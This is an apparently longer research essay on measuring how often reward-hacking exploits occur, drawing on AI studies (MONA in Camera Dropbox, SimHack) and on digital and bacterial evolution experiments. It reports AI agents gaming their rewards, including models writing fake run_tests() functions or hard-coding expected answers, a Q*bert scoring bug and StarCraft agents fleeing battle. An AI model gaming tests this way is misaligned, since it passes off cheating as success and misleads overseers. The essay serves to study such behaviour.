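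The entries are also not all independent. Of the 51 from Krakovna's list, 15 retell stories from Lehman and colleagues' collection and five more retell stories from Dharna and colleagues' sections on reward hacking. Retelling can also remove what little information there was about how common an exploit is. Lehman and colleagues write that "some evolved individuals" scored well by flipping over on a long pole, but in the list this becomes "The creatures developed a long vertical pole". The list also has no equivalent of the "often" in the CycleGAN story.

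When a collection omits the number of runs, the original researchers may still have published it. Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported three training runs for Q*bert, but the collections leave that number out. The spreadsheet links to original sources, so a volunteer could add columns for runs carried out and runs with the exploit, and fill in at least some of the rows.

### How selection hides the other runs

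Runs in which nothing unusual happened produce no story, so collections leave them out. The collection by Lehman and colleagues gives details of surprising runs that a paper would omit by reducing each run to a single data point, but it does not include the results of the other runs.

The existence of a story is weak evidence of how often runs find the exploit. Suppose researchers across a field carry out 1,000 runs in which an exploit is possible, and each run finds it with probability $p$. The chance that at least one run finds it, so that a story can exist, is practically 100% if $p$ is 50% and 99.996% if $p$ is 1%. Hearing the story therefore does almost nothing to distinguish these two cases. The chance drops to 63% if $p$ is 0.1% and to 9.5% if $p$ is 0.01%, so a story is some evidence that the exploit is not extremely rare, unless the field has carried out far more than 1,000 runs.

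The collections also select for surprise. More people see an exploit that turns up in nearly every run, so more people might submit it. But it also stops being surprising, and Lehman and colleagues note that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what evolution will do. It is hard to say which effect is stronger, so there is no obvious way to correct for this selection and work out how often an exploit occurs.

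### What the collections can establish without counts

The compilers could fairly reply that they set out to show that such behaviour exists and is widespread, not to measure its frequency, and one well-documented run is enough to prove that a simulator has a loophole. Most of the practical advice is also useful without counts. Lehman and colleagues tell researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly and to look for ways an agent could exploit harmless-looking design decisions. This is sensible even if only one run in a hundred goes wrong, because nobody knows in advance which run it will be.

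The stories come from dozens of research groups and from methods as different as evolved circuits and language models, which is good evidence that exploits are widespread in one sense. Nobody knows how common exploits are among projects, because nobody knows how many projects produced no such story. Lehman and colleagues suggest a survey of how often researchers experience surprise. This would provide a denominator, but it would count researchers instead of runs. A researcher who had seen one exploit in 500 runs and another who had seen 400 could both truthfully answer that it had happened to them.

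Dharna and colleagues make the stronger claim that creativity and mischief are "the rule and not the exception" for AI agents. They support it with similar tricks found by two different kinds of algorithm. In Lehman and colleagues' collection, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. Later, researchers training a simulated humanoid removed the rule that ended an attempt when the torso dropped too low, and the humanoid slid along on its hips.

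Both experiments used algorithms designed to search for many kinds of behaviour. MAP-Elites, which found the elbow walk, sorts solutions by how much of the time each foot touches the ground and keeps the fastest in each category. A robot whose feet never touch the ground competes only with others like it, so the algorithm can keep it even if it is slow. An ordinary training run that rewards only speed might discard the same gait immediately. The two cases show that different methods can find such tricks, but they are weak evidence about how often ordinary runs do.

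The reply also doesn't cover comparisons, and the collections contain several. In one, OpenAI researchers trained a Minecraft agent to imitate videos of human players, then applied reinforcement learning. The agent found that clicking an item in the recipe book and quickly closing the inventory made the item appear without being crafted. The item was useless, but the agent still got the reward for it. This happened when reinforcement learning started from a general model of human play, but not when it started from a model of the first few minutes of human games. The researchers suspect that the second model had a stronger tendency to craft items properly.

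That explanation is plausible, but the story does not include the number of runs started from each model. If 30% of runs found the trick regardless of the starting model, comparing one run from each model would produce this pattern about one time in five.

The same question applies to the NetHack story, in which earlier algorithms had not found the hallucination trick and the researchers speculate that their own explored more deeply. If every algorithm had a 5% chance of finding the trick per run, there would still be a 36% chance that twenty earlier runs all missed it. To judge a claim about what makes an exploit more likely, readers need the number of runs in each group being compared, even when they don't need it to accept that the exploit exists.

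### Two studies from 2026 that describe their runs

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* is a small study, but readers can judge how reliable its numbers are. Camera Dropbox is a game on a 4×4 grid in which an agent is meant to put a ball in a box while a camera watches. The agent can cheat by pushing another box in front of the camera, which lets it score twice.

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, is a training method meant to prevent such plans. The agent maximises the approval it expects over only the next $h$ steps:

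$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k A(s_{t+k},a_{t+k})\right],$$

where $A$ is an overseer's approval of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of later steps. The overseer looks further ahead than the agent does. Blocking the camera pays off only later, so an agent with a short horizon has no reason to do it unless the overseer approves.

In the original experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, and MONA with exact approval ended with 0%. The follow-up takes both figures from data the original team released. It lists the original results as averages of ten trials and says the agent "reliably converges" to cheating under ordinary training.

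An average alone does not establish how cheating was distributed across runs. An average of 91.5% of episodes could come from ten runs that each cheated at that rate, or from nine runs that always cheated and one that cheated in 15% of episodes.

The study's own experiments replaced the exact overseer with one that had learned from examples. It calls the results "predominantly single-seed runs" and lists the lack of averages over several seeds as an important gap. Its best run with a learned overseer never cheated but did what the designers intended in only 11.9% of episodes. Even if training had been longer, one run with no cheating would be compatible with cheating in up to 97.5% of runs.

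The run was also the best of a series with different settings. Most settings were run only once, so the best ones may have had a lucky run. Readers can see both problems because the paper states the number of runs and their length.

Deng and colleagues went much further in *SimHack*, with 325 runs that took about 9,000 GPU-hours, or some 28 per run. The models learned to solve programming problems in two environments with deliberate loopholes. In one, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will check its solution but is not shown the function, and it can write its own version that accepts a wrong solution. In the other, the model sees some of the tests and can write a program that just returns the expected answers.

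The reward for an answer is

$$r = 0.5\,C + 3\,P,$$

where $C$ is 1 if the program compiles and $P$ is 1 if it passes either the real tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes. Otherwise each is 0. Cheating thus earns the same full reward as a correct solution, and the reward alone cannot show which of the two a model has learned. A separate program labels every answer as correct, hacking or other, at every step of every run. A run therefore stays in the data whether or not it surprises anyone.

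The main results report when runs reached the threshold of 50% cheating (the onset), not how many did, but they still set limits on that number. If the median onset of ten runs comes before the last training step, at least five runs must have reached the threshold. The team plans to release the step-by-step records, which would let others calculate how many runs reached any given threshold.

The study also shows how unreliable a handful of runs can be. *SimHack* is the name of a simulator as well, which predicts onset without training the model in question. For each programming problem, it keeps the probabilities $S_t$ of the three kinds of answer. It then draws a random batch of answers $B_t$ and updates the probabilities. In simplified form,

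$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $\odot$ means that each probability is multiplied by its own factor. The $\alpha$ term strengthens or weakens existing behaviour, much like $\omega$ in the Price equation. The $\beta$ term lets cheating on one problem spread to others, including problems on which the model has hardly ever cheated.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of a small model and used it to rank eight training recipes for a larger one by median onset. The ranking correlated at 0.85 with the results of real runs. When they used five real runs per recipe to predict the ranking in five others, the correlation was only 0.67. The median of five runs is noisy, while the simulator can average over 100 simulated runs, which take little compute.

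The researchers in the collections mostly learned what to look for only after a run had found it. Neither the simulator nor the labelling program solves this problem. Deng and colleagues could write a detector in advance because they already knew the loopholes.

### What a report would need to include

Researchers who find an exploit by accident can still count the runs in which it appeared if they saved the agents or recordings from every run. They would need to state how many runs they carried out under the same settings, including those before they fixed the loophole. They should also say whether anything other than chance differed between the runs.

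The next item is the number of runs that found the exploit, along with the threshold used to decide whether a run counts. This number can only be interpreted alongside the number of runs that somebody checked. In one of Dharna and colleagues' stories, agents learning to fight battles in StarCraft II earned steadily more reward, and the team thought training was going well. The team saw only when they looked at the behaviour that the agents were running out of the area they controlled, which handed the fight to the game's own competent AI. If a team watches only its best run, the others may contain the same exploit without anyone knowing.

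The report should also give the length of each run and when the exploit first appeared in each run that found it, so that readers can tell a late discovery from a run that ended early. Separate results for each run can also reveal an unnoticed exploit. Reviewers of a paper on digital organisms pointed out that some of its data fell into two clusters. The organisms in some populations turned out to have found an unintended way to copy their whole genome twice, and their genomes were about double the usual length. An average over all populations would have hidden this difference.

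All of this takes little space. For the Q*bert scoring bug, two sentences would be enough.

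## Replicate populations in digital evolution

In their collection, Lehman and colleagues write that organisms that counted their steps along a trail evolved "in one run" of the Avida system. The original experiment had 50 runs. Avida researchers often report such totals because they run replicate populations, as biologists do with bacteria.

### How Avida works

Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993, according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*. An Avida organism is a short program with its own simulated processor. Its genome is a loop of simple instructions, which it must copy one at a time to reproduce. Copying errors sometimes change, delete or insert an instruction.

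A typical Avida world has room for 3,600 organisms. Each new organism replaces an existing one, so programs that copy themselves faster leave more descendants. The experimenter does not choose which organisms reproduce, but can reward certain tasks with extra processor time, so organisms that perform them run faster and reproduce sooner.

### Fifty populations and one difficult function

In 2003, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used Avida to test Darwin's idea that complex features evolve through simpler ones. They rewarded nine logic functions, each of which turns one or two strings of 32 binary digits into another string. Only one instruction, nand, performs logic. It gives 0 where both inputs have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build every other function from nands, and a function that needs at least $n$ of them multiplies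 the organism's processor time by $2^n$. An organism that performs several functions collects the product of their rewards,

$$2^{n_1} \times 2^{n_2} \times \cdots = 2^{\,n_1+n_2+\cdots},$$

which comes to about 34 million for all nine.

The hardest function, EQU (short for "equals"), gives 1 wherever the two inputs agree and 0 where they differ. It needs five nands, so it is worth a factor of 32. The shortest program the team could write for it had 19 instructions. In every population, an organism earned the reward only if all 32 digits were right.

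The team started 50 populations, each with a different seed, from an ancestor that could copy itself but could not perform any of the functions. Each population ran for about 15,900 ancestral generations. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 (46%, 95% interval 32 to 61%).

In another 50 populations, only EQU earned a reward, and none of them evolved it. The interval for that result is 0 to 7%, well below the interval for the first experiment. These populations still tried more different programs, an average of 21.5 million compared with 12.2 million in the first experiment, because their genomes tended to be smaller and their generations shorter.

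Lenski and colleagues also removed the rewards for one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time, and ran ten populations in each of the 36 resulting environments. EQU evolved at least once in every environment and in 124 of the 360 populations (34%), so no single simpler function or pair was essential. The drop from 46% could be due to chance (p = 0.076). Ten populations per environment are too few to rank the environments. If every population had the same 34% chance, about three environments would still have six or more successes and about three would have one or none.

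The contrast between 23 and 0 supports the earlier suggestion that rarity depends mostly on how many consecutive steps bring no advantage. The shortest known route from the ancestor to EQU took 16 mutations. When EQU was the only rewarded function, no step before the last could bring extra processor time. When simpler functions were also rewarded, selection kept many of the parts that EQU needed.

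The same could apply to exploits. A reward unrelated to a loophole may make the loophole much easier to find if earning that reward involves learning some of the same steps. In hide-and-seek, for example, seekers had learned to climb ramps long before they used one to get onto a box.

### Different routes to the same function

The 23 successful populations evolved EQU in very different ways. EQU first appeared after 51 to 721 steps, counting only generations in which the offspring differed genetically from its parent. The parents of the first EQU organisms performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each simpler function was missing from at least one of those parents.

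The last step to EQU took one mutation in 19 populations and two in the other four. Twenty of these 23 steps would have been harmful if EQU had not been rewarded, because they damaged other abilities.

In a population that Lenski and colleagues traced in detail, EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The mutation at step 110, which produced a genome that only two organisms ever had, was among the most harmful. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half.

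At the next step, a descendant gained EQU and lost the AND function. EQU multiplied rewards by 32, while the lost NAND and AND functions had multiplied them by 2 and 4, so the two mutations together multiplied the organism's rewards by $32/(2 \times 4) = 4$.

The team tested whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation or whether the mutation had just happened to come before a very useful one. When they reversed it in the first EQU organism, EQU disappeared. They repeated the check in the other populations. The step just before EQU had been harmful in five of the 23, and in three of those five, including this one, EQU depended on it.

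In the traced population, the lineage that evolved EQU therefore passed through two badly handicapped organisms in a world of 3,600. Had both died without offspring, EQU might have evolved later by another route, or not at all before the run ended. A graph of the population's average fitness would not show how much the outcome depended on these two organisms.

### A step counter in one population of fifty

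*A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution of a Complex Odometric Behavior* (Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues, 2013) describes a step counter that surprised the researchers, who were studying how memory evolves. They gave each organism its own grid with a winding trail of food. The organism could read the cell it was standing on, which contained food, food with a sign to turn, or nothing. An organism's bonus doubled with every new cell of the trail, and each step off the trail cancelled one doubling.

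Nothing marked the end of the trail, and an organism could find out what the next cell contained only by stepping onto it. The team therefore thought the best possible strategy was to walk one cell past the end and stop. Organisms in other populations did this, although Grabowski and colleagues do not say in how many of the other 49.

In one population, the organisms did better on trails with right turns, where they walked to the end, turned round and went back along the trail without leaving it. On trails with left turns, they still stepped one cell too far.

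The program contains a loop that adds 1 to a counter after every step and ends when the counter reaches 128. The organism gets the number 128 from an instruction that reads out its own position in the genome. An earlier version of the program had the same loop, but this instruction was at a different position. Then a mutation inserted another instruction earlier in the genome, which moved this one to position 128. The counter starts at 1, so the organism takes 127 steps in the loop. Both right-turn trails had exactly 127 steps after the third turn, a regularity the designers had not intended.

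When the team made a right-turn trail longer, the organism turned back before the end. On two unfamiliar trails, it failed to reproduce. It had not learned to detect the end of a trail, and it earned a perfect score through an accident in how the researchers had built the task. In this respect, the step counter is closer to an exploit than EQU is.

One population in 50 gives a frequency of 2%, with an interval of 0.05% to 11%. The count of one is less certain than the total of 50, because the team had not planned to look for step counting. They noticed it because the organism did better than they thought possible, and they might have overlooked a population that counted steps less successfully.

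The first organism to master both kinds of trail appeared around generation 9,600 of about 11,200. If the team had stopped at generation 9,000, they would have reported that none of the 50 populations had mastered both.

### Restarting evolution from saved points

Replay experiments, which biologists first used with bacteria, can show when a run became likely to succeed, which a count of successful runs does not. Researchers restart a population many times from several points in its history, with new chance events each time, and record the share of restarts from each point that succeed. They call this share the potentiation of the outcome at that point.

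*Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023) used a simplified trail task in which signs are numbers. Each organism gets its own random numbers for "left" and "right", so it must learn during its lifetime which is which. The first turn is always to the left, so an organism can store the first unfamiliar number as "left" and treat any other as "right".

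Researchers evolved 200 populations and tested the most common program from each in 100 trials. A program counted as learning only if it handled more than 90% of the situations correctly in every trial. Sixteen of the 200 passed. In the largest group, 140 populations, the program handled one kind of turn correctly and corrected itself after getting the other wrong. Two other populations had evolved learning and then lost it, so at least 18 had learned at some point.

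Ferguson and Ofria then traced the ancestry of four successful programs and restarted evolution 50 times from every fiftieth step. They did the same from every step where the success rate rose most. In one lineage, the chance of evolving learning was about 8% at the start, 20% at step 400 and 84% at step 500. A single mutation at step 484 brought the chance to 92%. That mutation made an instruction redundant and did not affect fitness at the time. Learning appeared 53 steps later.

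Each of the four lineages had one step that raised the chance by 36 to 64 percentage points. Two of these steps had no effect on fitness, one was beneficial and one was harmful. In the first lineage, the chance rose above 50% at step 432 but fell back to 20% by step 480, after mutations dismantled a potentially useful part of the program that was not yet in use.

With 50 restarts per step and a true chance near 50%, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 10 points. Even if the true chance stayed constant over 50 steps, the largest such difference would typically be about 22 points. Jumps of 36 to 64 points are hard to explain by sampling noise alone.

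Ferguson and Ofria's replays may also be biased toward success. *Summarizing Populations* (Escondo and Ferguson, 2026) compared ways of restarting a much simpler evolving system. Starting from an ancestor of the eventual winner, as Ferguson and Ofria did, consistently gave higher chances of success than restoring the whole population. In the original run, a new mutant has to survive among thousands of competitors, but in such a replay it starts with none. The two handicapped organisms that led to EQU would therefore look far more promising in a replay than they were in the original run.

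### Three successes in a thousand runs

Ferguson and Lalejini (2026) restored whole populations in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*. They evolved programs to classify numbers as small (below 1,000), large (above 2,000) or neither, running 1,000 populations of 500 programs each for 200 generations. Three populations produced a program that passed all 100 training cases and a further 1,000 test cases. In 529 populations, the best program at the end solved exactly 75% of the training cases.

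Three in 1,000 is a frequency of 0.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 0.9%. If the true frequency is 0.3%, a researcher would have less than a 1% chance of seeing a solution in three runs, and would need about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance.

Ferguson and Lalejini kept the seeds of the 1,000 populations rather than their complete histories, which would have taken a lot of space. They then reran the three successful populations exactly as before and saved every generation. This works only if the software gives identical results for the same seed. They restarted each of the three populations 100 times from every generation before its solution appeared, about 36,700 restarts in all.

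In the first population, the chance of success jumped from 1% to 40% at generation 39, while the best score stayed at 75%. The solution appeared at generation 75. At the time of the jump, this population had the same best score as the hundreds that would never get past 75%. In the second population, the chance rose from 5% to 62% as the best score went from 75% to 76%. In the third, the best score rose past 75% without any increase in the chance of success, which also fell substantially along the way. A solution became likely at generation 170, two generations before it appeared, when the best score had already reached 99%.

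Sudden jumps are therefore not just a result of starting from a single ancestor. They also need not coincide with a new mutation, since the first population's jump at generation 39 came without a change in its main line of descent. An earlier mutation may have only then begun to spread.

Researchers could use the same method to study exploits. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saved their three Q*bert agents at an intermediate point, when none was using the scoring bug. If those files still exist, restarting each agent many times would show whether one was already much more likely to find the bug, even if its score at that point didn't reflect this.

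### How far the counts apply to exploits

| Experiment | Outcome | Runs | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenski and colleagues, nine functions rewarded | EQU | 50 | 23 | 32 to 61% |
| Lenski and colleagues, only EQU rewarded | EQU | 50 | 0 | 0 to 7% |
| Grabowski and colleagues | Step counter | 50 | 1 | 0.05 to 11% |
| Ferguson and Ofria | Learning | 200 | 16 | 5 to 13% |
| Ferguson and Lalejini | Perfect solution | 1,000 | 3 | 0.06 to 0.9% |

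In these experiments, unlike in the famous anecdotes, the researchers reported the failures along with the successes, applied the same test to every run (except for the step counter), and could trace how a success came about through a stored or reproducible history.

The frequencies do not carry over to other tasks. Before their replays, Escondo and Ferguson ran the same algorithm 100 times on each of 100 randomly generated problems of the same size and type. On 80 of the problems, no run found the best solution. On one problem, 93 runs found it, and on each of the other 19, between 1 and 41 runs did.

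Apart from the step counter, the outcomes in the table are also ones the researchers wanted and chose to reward. They are good models of rare discovery, but they don't show how often evolution finds a way around what its designers intended.

The same design would work for measuring how often an exploit evolves, once one run has revealed it. For example, Ofria's organisms evolved not to copy themselves during tests. Researchers could restore the original test, start 50 populations and count how many evolve programs that reproduce only outside it.

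## Rare innovations in replicate microbial populations

In 1988 Lenski, who later led the Avida study of the EQU function, started an experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, all descended from one ancestor. After about 31,500 generations, bacteria in one of the twelve began to feed on citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot do when oxygen is present.

### Twelve populations under the same conditions

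In the experiment described in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011), a researcher moves 1% of each population into fresh medium every day. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold before the glucose runs out, which takes $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ doublings, or generations. Every 500 generations, the team freezes a sample of each population. The bacteria survive freezing, so the team can restart evolution from any of these samples.

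The twelve populations are nearly identical runs. Half carry a genetic marker that does not affect fitness in this medium, and all other differences between the populations arose by chance.

The medium contains about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. The citrate helps the bacteria take up iron. Bernard Davis developed the recipe around 1950 for a different kind of experiment. *E. coli* can break down citrate inside the cell, but when oxygen is present it does not make the transporter needed to bring citrate in. The flasks therefore contained a large, unintended food supply, similar to a loophole in a reward function.

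In January 2003, a researcher noticed that one flask was much cloudier than the others. Contamination had caused every earlier case, so the team discarded the population and restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000. The restarted culture turned cloudy within three weeks. This time the team tested the bacteria more closely and found that they were *E. coli*, grew on citrate, and carried mutations that distinguished this population from the other eleven.

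The team then tested 1,280 clones from the frozen samples to find when citrate use began (a clone is the descendants of a single cell). They found no citrate users up to generation 31,000. Citrate users made up about 0.5% of the population at generation 31,500, 15% and 19% in the next two samples, and only 1.1% at generation 33,000, just before they took over. The team suspects that the dip occurred because bacteria without the trait gained a mutation that was temporarily more useful than a weak ability to use citrate. Requiring a 5% share would put the onset at generation 32,000, and waiting for a cloudy flask would put it after 33,000.

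Citrate use evolved in one of the twelve populations, which gives a 95% interval of 0.2% to 38% for the chance that a population evolves it. The count is fairly secure, because the team tested more than 3,500 clones from the other eleven populations and found no citrate users. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trait had still evolved in only one population after 30 years.

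### A duplicated gene with a new promoter

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) sequenced the genomes of 29 clones from this population to find out what had changed. The gene *citT* codes for a citrate transporter, but the cell does not normally switch it on when oxygen is present. A cell starts reading a gene at its promoter, a stretch of DNA in front of the gene. The promoter of a neighbouring gene, *rnk*, is active when oxygen is present.

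In the first citrate users, a copying error had duplicated a segment of 2,933 DNA letters and placed the second copy directly behind the first. The segment contained *citT* and ended just inside *rnk*, so the duplication put the *rnk* promoter in front of the second copy of *citT*. This allowed the bacteria to make the transporter when oxygen was present.

The first version of the trait was very weak. When Blount and colleagues inserted a single copy of the new arrangement into a clone that could not use citrate, the clone took more than 60 hours after running out of glucose to begin growing on citrate. Transfers in the long-term experiment are only 24 hours apart, yet the altered clone still had a 1% advantage over the unaltered one.

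Further duplications soon increased the number of copies, to as many as nine in one clone. The clone that had grown very weakly on citrate with one copy grew strongly when the team gave it many. The extra copies can therefore explain why citrate users became dominant about 2,000 generations after they first appeared.

### Replaying evolution from frozen samples

The trait took a long time to evolve and appeared in only one population. One possible explanation was that it required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time. The other was contingency, meaning that earlier mutations in this population had made the trait possible, or at least more likely.

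Blount, Borland and Lenski tested the two explanations in experiments published in 2008 and reprinted in Blount's thesis. They revived clones that could not yet use citrate, taken from different points in the population's history, and let them evolve again. Clones from every period should evolve citrate use equally often if it required only a rare mutation, but later clones should do so more often if earlier mutations mattered.

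In the first experiment, 72 populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, the team spread large numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the main food and waited for colonies to appear. The table shows how many cultures produced citrate users.

| Generation of the revived clones | Original conditions, 3,700 generations | Citrate plates, 59 days | Citrate plates, 45 days |
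|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

The team averaged the generations that the successful cultures came from and compared the result with the averages from a million random reshufflings of the data. The successes came from later generations than expected by chance, with p-values of 0.0085, 0.0007 and 0.08 for the three experiments and below 0.0001 for all three combined. The third experiment was the largest but the least conclusive, mainly because a single clone from generation 20,000 produced two of its eight successes.

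These results are strong evidence that the mutation was not equally likely at all times. The trait was still hard to evolve, though. Of the 30 populations restarted from the latest period under the original conditions, 26 failed to evolve it in 3,700 generations, or about a year and a half of daily transfers. The team was therefore lucky that the sample they used for the restart in 2003 already contained citrate users. If they had gone back to generation 31,000, the innovation would probably have disappeared from the experiment, and nobody would have known that it wasn't contamination.

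Each replay began from a single clone, as in Ferguson and Ofria's experiments with digital organisms, so the success rates may differ from those of whole populations. This matters less when comparing periods, because all the replays began this way.

The team also checked whether the later bacteria simply mutated more often. They measured how often the bacteria regained the ability to use the sugar arabinose. The rates for the ancestor and the successful clones were within 1% of each other, so whatever had changed was specific to citrate.

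### What the earlier mutations did

By generation 20,000, the population had split into three branches that continued to coexist. Blount and colleagues identified the branch for most of the replayed clones. In the replays, the trait evolved in 8 of 37 clones from the branch that later produced the citrate users, compared with 4 of 152 from the other two branches combined. The team infers that at least two earlier mutations helped, one before the three branches separated and one in the successful branch.

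They then put many copies of the new *citT* arrangement into the original ancestor and into clones from each branch. All could grow on citrate, but only the clone from the successful branch grew quickly and reliably. The benefit of the same genetic change therefore depended heavily on the bacteria's evolutionary history.

The last step could happen in many ways. Among 19 citrate users that evolved in the replays and related tests, eight had duplications similar to the original one, but no two had the same boundaries. Six others had a piece of mobile DNA inserted in front of *citT*, where it could act as a promoter. If the earlier mutations had only made one particular rearrangement easier, the team would have expected the same rearrangement each time.

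Later work linked the earlier mutations to acetate. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* (Quandt et al., 2015) proposes that a mutation in the gene *gltA* improved growth on acetate and happened to prepare the bacteria to use citrate. Once the bacteria used citrate well, the mutation became a disadvantage, and further mutations compensated for it. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation* (2023) reports that access to citrate was harmful before the bacteria adapted to feeding on acetate released by other cells, and slightly beneficial afterwards. In the notation of the Price equation, $\bar{\omega}_1$ for citrate use rose from below 1 to just above it.

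A slight benefit is enough for a new lineage to survive only if its competitors are not improving faster. The 2023 study adds that mutations with large benefits became rarer as the twelve populations adapted, which allowed the weak early citrate users to survive. Leon and colleagues likewise argue that the innovation depended on the bacteria keeping their potential to adapt until competition subsided. An exploit that at first earns only slightly more reward than ordinary behaviour could face the same problem early in training, when there are still many ordinary ways to improve.

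### The dispute over whether citrate use is rare

In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within weeks. They concluded that the trait's rarity in Lenski's experiment was "an artifact of the experimental conditions".

In some flasks, citrate was the only food from the start. In others, the team added enough glucose or glycerol for about six generations of growth, left the bacteria with only citrate for the rest of the week, and then transferred 1% to fresh medium. At the citrate concentration used in Lenski's experiment, citrate users evolved within nine weeks in 15 of 16 flasks of the laboratory strain K-12, 4 of 12 flasks of strain B, and 6 of 12 flasks of REL606, the strain from which Lenski's populations descend.

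The weekly schedule probably explains much of the difference. A bacterium that needs 60 hours to switch to citrate cannot do so before a daily transfer, but weekly transfers leave it several days to grow after the switch. Blount and colleagues had already pointed out in 2012 that the first citrate users were too weak to exploit citrate under daily transfers.

The other food in the flasks also mattered. In Van Hofwegen and colleagues' list of strains, five of the six successes with REL606 came from flasks with glycerol. The sixth came from a flask with glucose, the sugar in Lenski's medium, and appeared on day 63, at the end of the nine weeks.

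Selection for citrate use cannot be the whole explanation, because Lenski's group had also applied it. They had spread more than eight trillion ancestral cells on citrate plates and found no citrate users. Results for the same starting strain therefore differ greatly with the conditions.

| Conditions for the ancestral strain | Duration | Cultures | With citrate users | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
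| Daily transfers, glucose | 31,500 generations | 12 | 1 | 0.2 to 38% |
| Weekly transfers, glucose or glycerol | 9 weeks | 12 | 6 | 21 to 79% |
| Citrate plates | 45 days | 480 | 0 | 0 to 0.8% |

A rough calculation suggests that the weekly transfers did more than reveal mutants that would have arisen anyway. Lenski's group estimated from the plates that the ancestor produces at most $3.6 \times 10^{-13}$ citrate users per cell per generation. If each of the 12 weekly flasks grew about 2.5 billion new cells after each of nine transfers, the flasks produced about 270 billion cells in total, and the expected number of citrate users was below 0.1. Yet citrate users appeared in six of the flasks. Perhaps the relevant mutations occurred during the long periods of starvation, or perhaps the repeated transfers let bacteria with a very weak form of the trait increase and mutate again.

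Blount and Lenski replied in an essay on Lenski's blog, disputing the description of the events as rapid, among other points. Van Hofwegen and colleagues reported citrate users after as few as 12 generations, but this figure counts only the growth after each transfer. Twelve generations took two weeks, and the bacteria spent most of that time without glucose or glycerol. Measured in days, the trait still evolved far faster than in the long-term experiment, but comparing 12 generations with 31,500 exaggerates the difference.

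The two sides also use "contingency" differently. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* (2024) notes that the word can mean an unlikely event or an event that depends on an earlier one. Van Hofwegen and colleagues showed that citrate use is not unlikely under some conditions, which is compatible with the replays' finding that, under fixed conditions, success depended on a clone's history.

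Testing contingency under weekly transfers would require starting some flasks with the ancestor and others with clones from later generations of Lenski's population. If the later clones succeeded more often than the ancestor, history would matter there too. If both succeeded equally often, the prerequisites would matter only under Lenski's conditions.

*Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype* (Minnich and Hovde, 2025) responds to a study that cited their work and modelled the long-term experiment as a game of poker. Minnich and Hovde explain that their earlier remark that the experiment negated contingency referred to Lenski's view, before the citrate users appeared, that all twelve populations were following the same path. They also note that no other population has evolved citrate use in the 20 years since.

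The frequency of citrate use in *E. coli* therefore depends on the experimental conditions and the length of the runs. The same is true of exploits. If one laboratory finds an exploit in half its runs and another finds it in none, the cause may be a setting that neither considered important, such as episode length.

### A new receptor in a quarter of virus populations

A virus experiment gives a more precise frequency because it had more populations. Phage lambda infects *E. coli* by attaching to LamB, a protein on the cell's surface. In an experiment that Meyer, Dobias and colleagues published in 2012, the virus evolved to use a second protein, OmpF, in 24 of 96 populations. *Host-parasite coevolution promotes innovation through deformations in fitness landscapes* (2022) confirms this count and reports two smaller repeats in which 3 of 12 populations evolved the ability. The 95% interval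 is 17 to 35% for 24 of 96, compared with 5 to 57% for 3 of 12.

The bacteria and the virus evolve together, so each changes the conditions for the other, as in self-play. *More evolvable bacteriophages better suppress their host* describes the usual sequence. The bacteria first evolve mutations in the gene *malT* that interfere with LamB production and make them almost completely resistant. A virus that can attach to OmpF then has a great advantage.

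But the bacteria can also evolve mutations in the genes *manYZ*, which make it harder for the virus to get its DNA into the cell. These mutations should reduce the benefit of using a new receptor, because the virus must still get its DNA inside after it attaches. Chance events in the bacteria can therefore affect whether the virus innovates.

In the 2022 study, researchers started 12 populations with resistant bacteria that already had a *malT* mutation, and the virus did not evolve to use OmpF in any of them within 31 days. Early resistance might be expected to speed up this change, but at the usual frequency of 25%, the chance of seeing it in none of the populations would have been $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%. The virus apparently needed some time with susceptible bacteria first. The order of events also mattered in hide-and-seek, where surfing became useful only after the hiders had learned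 ramp defence.

### Estimating the number of events from the cultures without any

The same innovation may have arisen more than once in some of the 24 successful populations, so there could have been more than 24 events. The zero-class method estimates the average number of events per population from the fraction of populations in which none occurred. It comes from Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück's 1943 study of how bacteria become resistant to viruses. Greenspan and Kukan (2024) recount the study's history in *Historical Highlight*.

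If events are rare and independent, the number per culture follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of $m$ events per culture, the share of cultures without any is

$$P_0 = e^{-m}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = -\ln P_0.$$

In the lambda experiment, 72 of 96 populations did not evolve the new receptor, which gives

$$m = -\ln\frac{72}{96} = -\ln 0.75 \approx 0.29.$$

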